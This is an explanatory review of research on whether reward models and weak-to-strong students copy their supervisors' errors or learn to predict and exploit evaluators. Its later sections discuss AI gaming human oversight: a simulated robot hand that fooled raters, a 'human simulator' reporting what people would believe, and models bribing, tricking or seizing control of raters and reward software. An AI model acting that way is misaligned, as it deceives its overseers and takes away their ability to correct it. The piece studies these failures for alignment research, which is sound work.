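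Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on new pairs designed to penalise each feature. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner as the winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with extra examples from Chatbot Arena, was enough to change the models' preferences. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

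| Feature | How often models chose the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only for jargon and vagueness did disagreement fall by clearly more than chance would explain. The new pairs always labeled the response with the feature as worse, so they trained the models to choose the feature less often, whether or not people liked it. This appears to have overcorrected the models on lists and agreement, where they had not been choosing the feature more often than people did.

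The retraining is good evidence that labels can change these preferences quickly. It is weaker evidence that labels caused them in the first place.

### Do reward models exaggerate a bias?

In theory, a reward model with enough labels and capacity should reproduce the raters' biases at their actual size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this ideal case and attributes any tilt towards agreement in the learned reward to the raters' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that real reward models often exaggerate biases. On the matched pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

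Reward models can seem to exaggerate a bias partly because researchers count the share of pairs won, which shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. If raters choose lists 65.5% of the time, a reward model that copies their preference exactly gives lists a bonus of 0.64 points. When two answers are otherwise identical, a bonus of any size makes the list score higher, so this model would choose the list in every pair.

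Zhang and colleagues found exclamation marks in 15.4% of the winning answers and 15.9% of the losing ones in a collection of 700,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on that collection chose the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of matched pairs. The model might have exaggerated the skew in the data, or learned a tiny penalty that decides the outcome when nothing else differs. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the gap between the two versions' scores with how often raters choose each version.

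But this can't explain the results for length and jargon, where the reward models departed from human preferences rather than exaggerating them. People mostly rejected the padded and jargon-filled versions, so a perfect copy of their preferences would almost always reject them.

A reward model can also learn a bias that the raters never had if quality is hard for it to judge. Suppose raters ignore length and choose the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A model that can measure length but not quality learns to give the longer answer a bonus of 0.49 points, while a model that can judge quality learns no such bonus.

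If this is a common cause, more capable reward models should have weaker biases of this sort. More labels would help only if they enabled the model to learn quality, and they would not remove a bonus that the raters themselves gave. I found no test of this prediction that measures how a reward model's preference for length or agreement changes with its size.

This explanation also doesn't easily fit the Skywork models. In the sample of their training data, the correlation between length and winning was close to that in the matched pairs, where people usually chose the shorter version. The labels are therefore not a simple explanation for a preference for long answers.

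### Preferences from before the labels

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and the reward model may keep some of that model's preferences.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". They had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama, while the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement and "freedom" higher. Gemma and Llama themselves showed the same difference before any reward training.

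The ten reward models differed in more than the language models they were built from, so Christian and colleagues trained their own with the same labels and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with 77,000 Skywork comparisons it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference, but that did not close the gap between either model and a third one, Qwen. Other researchers had trained two reward models with a method that preserves more of the original language model, and these still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

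Using larger models may not solve this. When Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models directly, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size, across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. That comparison involved no preference labels, so it doesn't show how well labels would correct the larger models.

These findings concern values expressed in single words. Few preference datasets contain many questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels do little to change the preference a reward model starts with. Length and layout vary in almost every comparison, so labels should have much more influence there. The evidence that formatting preferences also come from pretraining is weak. After Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type, their reward model still chose bold in 57.5% of 200 pairs. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so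 the preference is barely distinguishable from chance. The model might also have learned it from other features of the remaining answers.

The Skywork models' preference for long answers could plausibly come from pretraining, especially since two of the four were a kind that preserves more of the original language model. Testing this would require measuring the preference before and after reward training, and repeating the training with labels that favour short answers. Zhang and colleagues did something similar to the second step, but for lists instead of length. They kept the starting model fixed and found that adding about a hundred labels was enough to create a preference for lists.

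## Does a more capable student copy its supervisor's errors?

A model that starts with a lot of knowledge may be able to tell that some of its training labels are wrong. This becomes more important as models become more capable than the people and programs that judge them. A student more capable than its supervisor could learn the task from the labels without copying the supervisor's mistakes. But it could also learn to predict the supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the labels.

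Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling on its performance. The larger model usually became more accurate than its supervisor, which they call weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the share of the gap that the student recovers:

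(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", the supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the images correctly. The student reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%. A student that copied every error would recover nothing. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Students recovered much less when they learned to predict preferences between chatbot answers.

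### Equal accuracy, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. Their task was classification, and a similar comparison seems to be missing for reward models.

The supervisors and the student were linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and add up the results. The features were those a mid-sized model computes internally for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

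With these labels, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. On new questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. This is a sign of copying, because a student that answered everything correctly would agree only when the supervisor was right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

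Burns and colleagues next flipped correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than they were. Nothing in a question predicts whether its label is flipped, so on new questions a student can't agree with such labels more often than the labels are right. For example, if the labels are right 80% of the time and the student is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions.

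The last test combined both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped various fractions of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student was still about as accurate as that supervisor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor is right 85% of the time and that 20% of its labels are then flipped. The resulting labels are right 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of the time. A student that ignores the flips but copies everything else is right 85% of the time and agrees with its training labels 80% of the time. It is 14 points more accurate than those labels, but it still makes all of the supervisor's mistakes.

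This is good evidence that a learner can drop random errors and keep regular ones from the same labels. However, the design made the regular errors unusually easy to copy, because the student had all the supervisor's features and used the same kind of classifier.

Burns and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned language models on labels with several kinds of errors, always at a real weak model's error rate. They flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the examples where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident or most confidently right. The share of the gap recovered varied widely with the kind of error. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. They quickly learned errors on the longest prompts. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first and learned the errors later.

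Description length may explain this order. If 20% of the labels are wrong, recording which ones adds about 0.72 bits per label to the description. A 20-bit rule that accounts for all the errors, such as "the labels on very long prompts are reversed", therefore shortens the description once there are 28 labels. A weak model's errors are also regular, because the model would make them again, but a rule that predicts them might take thousands of bits. A 5,000-bit rule would need about 6,900 labels to shorten the description.

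### Inherited and filtered errors

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a geometric account of how a student can improve on its supervisor. Picture all the functions that the student can represent as a flat surface, with the supervisor's labels as a point above it. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the surface, directly below the labels. If the truth also lies on the surface, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

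supervisor's error = student's error + misfit.

Each term is a mean squared difference, and the misfit is the one between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by exactly the size of the misfit. More generally, it improves by at least that much if its possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.

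The supervisor's error has a part along the surface, which the student copies, and a part perpendicular to it, which the student filters out. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 5. If 1 of that lies along the surface and 4 perpendicular to it, the student's squared error is 1. If 4 lies along the surface and 1 perpendicular to it, the student's squared error is 4, although the supervisor is just as accurate.

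The theorem assumes squared error, a truth that the student can represent, and enough labels to find the best fit. Charikar and colleagues show that a similar result holds, with additional error terms, when labels are limited and the student can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification.

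Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with two directions, only one of which the student can represent. The truth has a component of squared size 2 in the direction the student can't represent, so even perfect labels would leave the student with a mean squared error, or risk, of 2. One supervisor has a squared error of 8 and another has 2, for an average of 5. Each supervisor's error lies entirely in one direction, and the two errors lie in different directions.

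| Direction of the larger error | Supervisors' average risk | Average error inherited | Risk with perfect labels | Student's average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the student can't represent | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The one the student can represent | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In the lower row, the student does worse than its supervisors, although perfect labels would have made it much better than they are.

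A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. Li and Cai prove that if a developer weights several supervisors to make their combined labels as accurate as possible, the student's avoidable error can be any number of times larger than with the best weights. This happens when one supervisor makes large errors that the student would filter out and only small errors that the student would inherit. Weighting by accuracy gives that supervisor almost no influence, although the student should rely on it. Similarly, a rater who often clicks the wrong button could be a better teacher than a more accurate one who always prefers lists.

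*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher and student that are both linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, and one of its results fits this account. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise in its training data, and under suitable conditions a student with a well-chosen penalty can correct part of this error. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never do better than the teacher. Too large a penalty makes the teacher systematically underestimate effects, and a student with the same sort of penalty can only shrink the estimates further.

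### Unlabelled data cannot show which supervisor to trust

A developer might hope to train a student on each supervisor's labels and work out which supervisor is better without any correct labels. Li and Cai show that this can be impossible even with unlimited unlabelled data. In their example, each question has three independent features, u, z and v, which are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The correct answer is either ½u + v on every question or its exact opposite. The resulting mean squared errors are:

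| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The choice of supervisor depends on which column is real, but the developer can't tell this from the questions and answers, because they are the same in both columns. The best mixture of labels gives the better supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the other 3/8, which reduces the student's error to 2. If the developer swaps these weights by mistake, the error is 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in either case, and without correct labels, no method of choosing weights can guarantee a lower expected error. To tell which supervisor is better, the developer needs either some correct labels or outside knowledge of how the supervisors went wrong.

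The example also shows why a student's improvement over its supervisor is a bad measure of that supervisor's value. When the truth is ½u + v, supervisor 2's student has an error 3 lower than its supervisor's, while supervisor 1's student has an error 1 higher than its supervisor's. Yet supervisor 1's student has about half the error of supervisor 2's student, 4.25 compared with 8.25.

These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear model on top of a network's fixed features. They don't cover fine-tuning of a whole network, except as a linear approximation. Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data. In one set of constructed supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but 0.34 when they had more structure.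 It is unknown how often real evaluators resemble the structured case.

### An error can be simple for one student and complex for another

In the geometric account, a student filters out the errors it can't represent. But a large neural network can represent almost any set of errors, since it can even memorise random labels. If it leaves some errors out, it must be because they are harder to learn than the truth.

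*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes how this can happen in networks whose internal features are random and fixed. If training stops early, the student has learned the components of the supervisor's function up to a certain degree of complexity, but its more complex components have barely changed from their starting values. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they rely on the student's greater capacity, different regularisation, or early stopping. All three involve a difference between the student and its supervisor, or between how they were trained.

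The prediction about simplicity therefore has to be made for a particular student. It depends on how many bits are needed to describe an error *given what the student already represents*, as with the rule for quality in the earlier example.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same sentence with "incorrect". The supervisor's errors were as complicated as before, but the student could now reproduce them by copying one word. The average share of the gap it recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues also added a training objective that rewards confident answers even when they contradict the supervisor. This objective had raised the share to about 0.8 on the original prompts, but with the verdict in the prompt the share was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108.

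A student can learn a rule for predicting its supervisor even if the rule isn't short in itself. If the student has an easy way to work out what the supervisor will say, it can learn all of the supervisor's regular errors at once, including those too complicated to learn separately.

### When student and supervisor make the same mistakes

A student may also need no extra information to reproduce a supervisor's error, because it already makes the same error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' errors overlap beyond chance. For a simple version of the measure, suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway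 from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for the probability that each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. Students that were less similar to their supervisor before training gained more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, and controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor weakens the correlation to −0.35. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause. To do that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

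In the same experiment, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the student got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. Since the tasks have two possible answers, it repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%, even though it had the knowledge to avoid it.

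Goel and colleagues trained the student separately on correct labels and on the supervisor's labels. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some of it may be chance, because two training runs on the same correct labels would also differ on some questions. A second run on correct labels would show how much.

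If students gain from supervisors that know different things, they would gain less if AI models became more alike. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

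Shared errors also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine language models decide whether other models' free-text answers were correct. After controlling for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

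A judge that has learned a false answer will probably mark it as correct. If the student has learned the same answer, the label reinforces the mistake without the student having to infer any rule about the judge. Adding more AI judges would not help if they have learned it too. Shared errors differ in this way from the complicated errors of a weak supervisor, which a better-informed student has some chance of not learning.

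### Students can correct labels early and copy them later

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can learn to use information that its supervisor can't. In the paper's artificial data, each example contains noise and either easy clues, hard clues or both, much as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so its labels are guesses when an example has only hard ones. But it labels the examples with both kinds correctly, and from those the student can learn which labels the hard clues indicate.

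In a simulation, 40% of examples had only easy clues, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. A weak model that is right whenever it sees an easy clue and guesses otherwise should reach 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85%, and the trained one reached 85.1%. The student's results depended on how many of the weak model's labels it received:

- **75 labels:** it fitted all of them but was about as accurate as the weak model on new examples.
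- **2,000 labels:** it took longer to improve on new examples but eventually did better than the weak model.
- **20,000 labels:** it soon became almost perfect on new examples, while still disagreeing with many of the training labels. With further training it fitted more of those labels and became less accurate.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student goes through an early stage when it gives the true answer for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. They observe the later decline in experiments but do not prove that it must happen. In their explanation, the wrong labels come to dominate training, as they can with random label errors, and the student begins to forget the hard clues.

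A similar pattern appeared with altered images of handwritten digits. The student's advantage over its supervisor fell from 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 labels to 0.7 with 2,500. But accuracy varied by one to three points between runs, with only five runs for each number of labels, so the decline might be due to chance.

Larger models provide stronger evidence. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen every label once. Repeated exposure to individual labels can't explain this, so the student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on language tasks. But Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find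 the peak, so a developer without them can't use this method.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student's improvement over its supervisor can't exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement. If training eliminated it, the student would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor, and its confidence would be wrong in the same ways.

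Early stopping can therefore help with some systematic errors as well as random ones, if the student learns the errors more slowly than the task. This is plausible for the complicated mistakes of a weak model. But when the errors followed a rule about the length of the prompt, Burns and colleagues found that the student learned them much sooner, which leaves little time to stop.

### Stronger students, weak models and people

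Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did on questions where the supervisor was wrong, even though larger students have more capacity to learn its errors. The trend remained when the researchers measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched, instead of counting matching answers.

A plausible reason is that a larger model already represents the task better, so learning the correct rule takes few additional bits. A small model's errors come from its own limitations, and a larger model may have no feature that predicts them. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' errors are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. By the earlier accounting, more labels should weaken this protection, because they make longer rules worth learning.

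It is less clear that stronger students will copy fewer *human* errors. There is no obvious reason why errors that follow a short rule, such as a preference for lists, would be harder for a larger student to learn. A larger student may also be better at predicting people's more complicated errors, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore imitate human supervisors more easily than the students in their experiments imitated weak models.

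The experiment with chatbot preferences can't settle whether students copy their supervisors' errors, because its "correct" labels were themselves human choices. A student that learned the raters' fondness for some irrelevant feature would have scored as more accurate. In the other tasks, the students had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out than they would be on problems that no human can solve. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern. The student's underlying network had never seen any image labels, yet the student recovered 42% of the gap.

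A more direct test would use people as the weak supervisors and have them label questions that have known answers but that people often get wrong. Researchers could train students of several sizes on these labels and count how often each repeats the mistakes. They would need to count errors due to tone or length separately from errors due to missing knowledge, because a larger student might copy fewer of one kind and more of the other.

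## Will a trained model learn what is good or what the evaluator will say?

A student model that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may have learned a few separate habits, such as favouring lists, or it may have learned more generally to predict the supervisor's verdicts. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary questions, but the difference appears when there is a new way to mislead the supervisor. A student that predicts verdicts can work out that the new trick will succeed, whereas one that has only learned a few habits has no rule for it.

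### An argument in four steps

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of this worry in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 20 concerns human raters, who make what he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The argument has four steps:

- Raters' errors follow rules with short descriptions.
- The best explanation of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too.
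- Training produces a model that has learned this explanation and acts to get high ratings.
- If the model is capable enough, the result is catastrophic.

The evidence on raters only partly supports the claim about short rules. A preference for lists has a short description, but the factual errors that raters miss don't.

The claim about the best explanation follows from arithmetic and holds for any large enough set of labels. But a model can predict an error without making it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses this to explain why the networks resist uneven label noise: as with the mislabelled digits, an error changes a network's answer only where the error is the most common label.

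Item 20 describes what would happen *if* a system learned and maximised human ratings perfectly. It doesn't claim that training will produce a model that pursues high ratings. Wentworth stresses this in Tyre and Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue about the item. He notes that it is compatible with a world where developers train an AI on examples of happy and unhappy people, ask for more of the happy kind, and get it.

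The claim about catastrophe also relies on other parts of the essay. In the copy hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but not from a failure that kills everyone. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions would therefore have to carry over to dangerous ones on the first try.

### Three things a model could learn

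Suppose a chatbot gives a confident, list-formatted answer that cites a nonexistent scientific paper. A model that had learned what makes answers good would lower the score for the invented paper. A model that had also learned a few rules for the rater's biases would do the same, but would raise the score somewhat for the confidence and the list. A full model of the evaluator would predict whether this rater will look the paper up and, if not, give the answer full credit.

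Some invented numbers show when each of these gives the shortest description of the labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and none of the errors are random. A few bias rules account for six of the ten percentage points, and the raters' ignorance accounts for the other four. The learner already has a concept of a good answer, so "better wins" takes only 50 bits to state. The bias rules take another 60 bits, and a full model of the raters takes 100,000.

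| What the learner states | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 97 bits | 4,740 | 469,050 |
| The truth plus bias rules | 134 bits | 2,530 | 242,400 |
| A full model of the raters | 100,000 bits | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The bias rules become worth stating after about 265 labels, and the full model after about 412,000. A learner trained on a number of labels between these would have some bad habits but no general ability to predict what fools its raters.

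A language model trained on a lot of text about people may need far fewer bits to specify its raters. If it needed only 2,000 bits, the full model would give the shortest description after about 7,800 labels.

### Short programs and small circuits

Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, drew a similar distinction in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization". He imagined two systems that label videos, one that predicts which label a human would give and another that connects videos with descriptions directly, roughly as a human brain does.

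The two systems might agree on every ordinary video. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the system that predicts human labels might answer "apple", because a human might take the money. The other system would not, because the video shows only text. A search for the video that the first system is most certain to label "apple" could also turn up a bribe or a threat.

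Christiano suggested that a search for short programs would tend to find the system that predicts humans, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the one that labels videos directly. A program can use a loop to repeat an operation a million times, and writing down the number of repetitions takes only about 20 bits, but a circuit without loops needs a million copies of the operation. Working through a person's reasoning step by step might therefore have a short description as a program but require an enormous circuit. Such a program would also reproduce the person's errors, which a direct labeller would have to list separately.

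The objection that networks are fixed circuits has some bearing on which errors they learn. A network that answers in a single pass has a limited number of operations, which should favour direct judgment over simulating a rater. A language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers runs the same network repeatedly, much like a loop in a program. It can probably do more reasoning about its evaluator, although training won't necessarily lead it to do so.

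### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, develops the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. People judge the plan by watching the forecast. If a plan would put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the forecast looks fine. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it couldn't have forecast the picture.

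The developers would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened. It could learn to do this in two ways:

- **A direct translator** finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

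If people label even one case wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalized. If people make no mistakes, the two fit equally well, and which one is learned depends on the learner's other preferences, such as a preference for simplicity.

A preference for simplicity may favour either the translator or the simulator, depending on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. The simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions, so its size depends only on people. The translator only needs to locate a few concepts, which could make it smaller if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. But if the predictor represented the room atom by atom, explaining which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond might take more bits than describing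 a person's reasoning.

Christiano and colleagues think limiting computation is more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to process the video from scratch. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator needs a lot of extra computation.

They also consider penalising reporters that wait for the finished video, since the predictor may represent a theft before it has worked out what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal the diamond, but already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter trained to answer early could answer "safe" at that point.

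The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many things a person might believe after watching the video.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples are not predictions about ordinary networks. But *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that ruling out the human simulator would not be enough. A reporter could also learn reasoning of its own that fits all the training answers without simulating anyone, and still be wrong on harder questions.

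If training favours the translator when the labels are perfect, it will still favour it when some labels are wrong. Suppose that the translator's description is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, and that the simulator predicts every human mistake. With 100,000 labels, people could make about 1,300 mistakes before the simulator had the shorter total description. With a million labels, they could make only about 860, or less than one in a thousand. Collecting more labels with the same rate of systematic error therefore favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues similarly observe that a learner that needs fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate.

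When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, the student model needed almost no bits to predict the evaluator, and it did little else. Nobody knows how many bits a model needs to predict real human raters.

### Would a slightly wrong reward be a disaster?

In Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue, Eli Tyre accepts that raters are biased but asks why this should be catastrophic. He suggests that a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction would only lose some value in the places where it is wrong.

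Wentworth agrees that a reward that was approximately right everywhere would be fine, but he worries that ratings are close to what people want in some situations and wildly wrong in others. His first example is a theme park visitor who may spend 95% of the day in queues, though the queues may make up only 30% of what the visitor remembers, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt. People also tend to underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. These ordinary examples show that ratings can be unreliable, but they fall far short of showing that pursuing them would be fatal.

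The more important part of Wentworth's answer is that training will tend to make satisfying the rating process the model's goal, even if the model understands human happiness perfectly well. Suppose a capable model has one concept of human happiness and another of the process that produces its ratings. Whenever the best action for human happiness differs from the one that would be rated highest, the highest-rated action earns more reward during training. Once the model has more power, it could get good ratings by taking control of the raters, or of the software that records their verdicts.

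Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour. A model might also learn simple values before it has a clear idea of how its ratings come about. It could learn not to violate people's bodies from separate examples in which stabbing, shooting and freezing people are bad. Tyre recognises that this requires just the right amount of generalisation. A model that generalised too little might avoid only the particular kinds of violence it had seen, while one that generalised too far might reduce all the examples to "avoid bad ratings".

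A short rule against violence needs far fewer examples than a full model of the raters before it shortens the total description, so a learner that prefers simplicity would adopt it earlier. This gives Tyre some support, but it doesn't settle whether the early rule would last. An ideal learner would replace it as soon as another description became shorter, while gradient descent may leave it in place if it seldom reduces the reward.

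Wentworth replies with a case in which punishment would not help. Developers put the AI in a simulation where it could force the raters to approve of everything, and they give it a bad rating if it does. A model that knows how its training works could reason that the real raters, outside the simulation, will disapprove, and so not force the simulated ones. Later, when it is able to force the real raters to approve, the same reasoning would lead it to do so. The model pursues high ratings in both situations, without needing a long-term plan or any intention to deceive, so its good behaviour in the simulation is no evidence against that goal.

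This reply assumes that the model has a detailed picture of its own training and uses that picture to choose actions. Tyre is not sure that capable models have to work that way. GPT-4 was already quite general, and Tyre guesses that it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner with a single goal.

Tyre also asks what would happen if the raters knew everything. Wentworth answers that the pressure towards pursuing ratings would mostly disappear, because ratings and happiness would never conflict during training. Which of them the model learned to pursue would then depend on other factors, such as a simplicity prior. The prior has a smaller role when raters make systematic mistakes, because the goal of high ratings then fits the training signal better than the goal of happiness does. A preference for a simpler goal can delay the model's adoption of the ratings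 goal but can't make the two goals fit equally well.

### A robot hand, and the case for optimism

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The raters' error was systematic, because they couldn't judge depth from a single camera. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

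Wentworth and Zack Davis, another writer on AI risk, draw different lessons from this example. They wrote part of their exchange in the voices of two fictional characters, an optimist and a pessimist, so neither writer necessarily holds every view he put forward.

Davis's optimist points out that the robot hand learned everything by trial and error. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and training on human feedback changes it comparatively little. When Davis asked GPT-4 how a system might get better ratings, the seventh of its eight suggestions was to offer raters incentives to mislabel. Yet chatbots don't normally try to bribe their raters. A model can describe a strategy because it has read about it, without using it to get reward.

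Wentworth's pessimist answers that bribes are a bad strategy. Raters know that the chatbot can't pay them, so tricking them works better. A model that has read most of the internet should also be better at predicting what will fool people. The example above, where the number of bits needed for a full rater model falls from 100,000 to 2,000, is a version of this argument. But the same reading also gives the model a better concept of a good answer, so the argument doesn't show which of the two the model will use.

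Davis's other reason for optimism is that developers limit how far the policy can drift from the original language model, usually by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This measures how improbable the policy's answers would have been for the original model. If half of the original model's answers flatter the user, a policy that always flatters but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of one bit per answer. If only one in 1,000 of the original answers contains a threat, a policy that always threatens has a divergence of about ten bits per answer.

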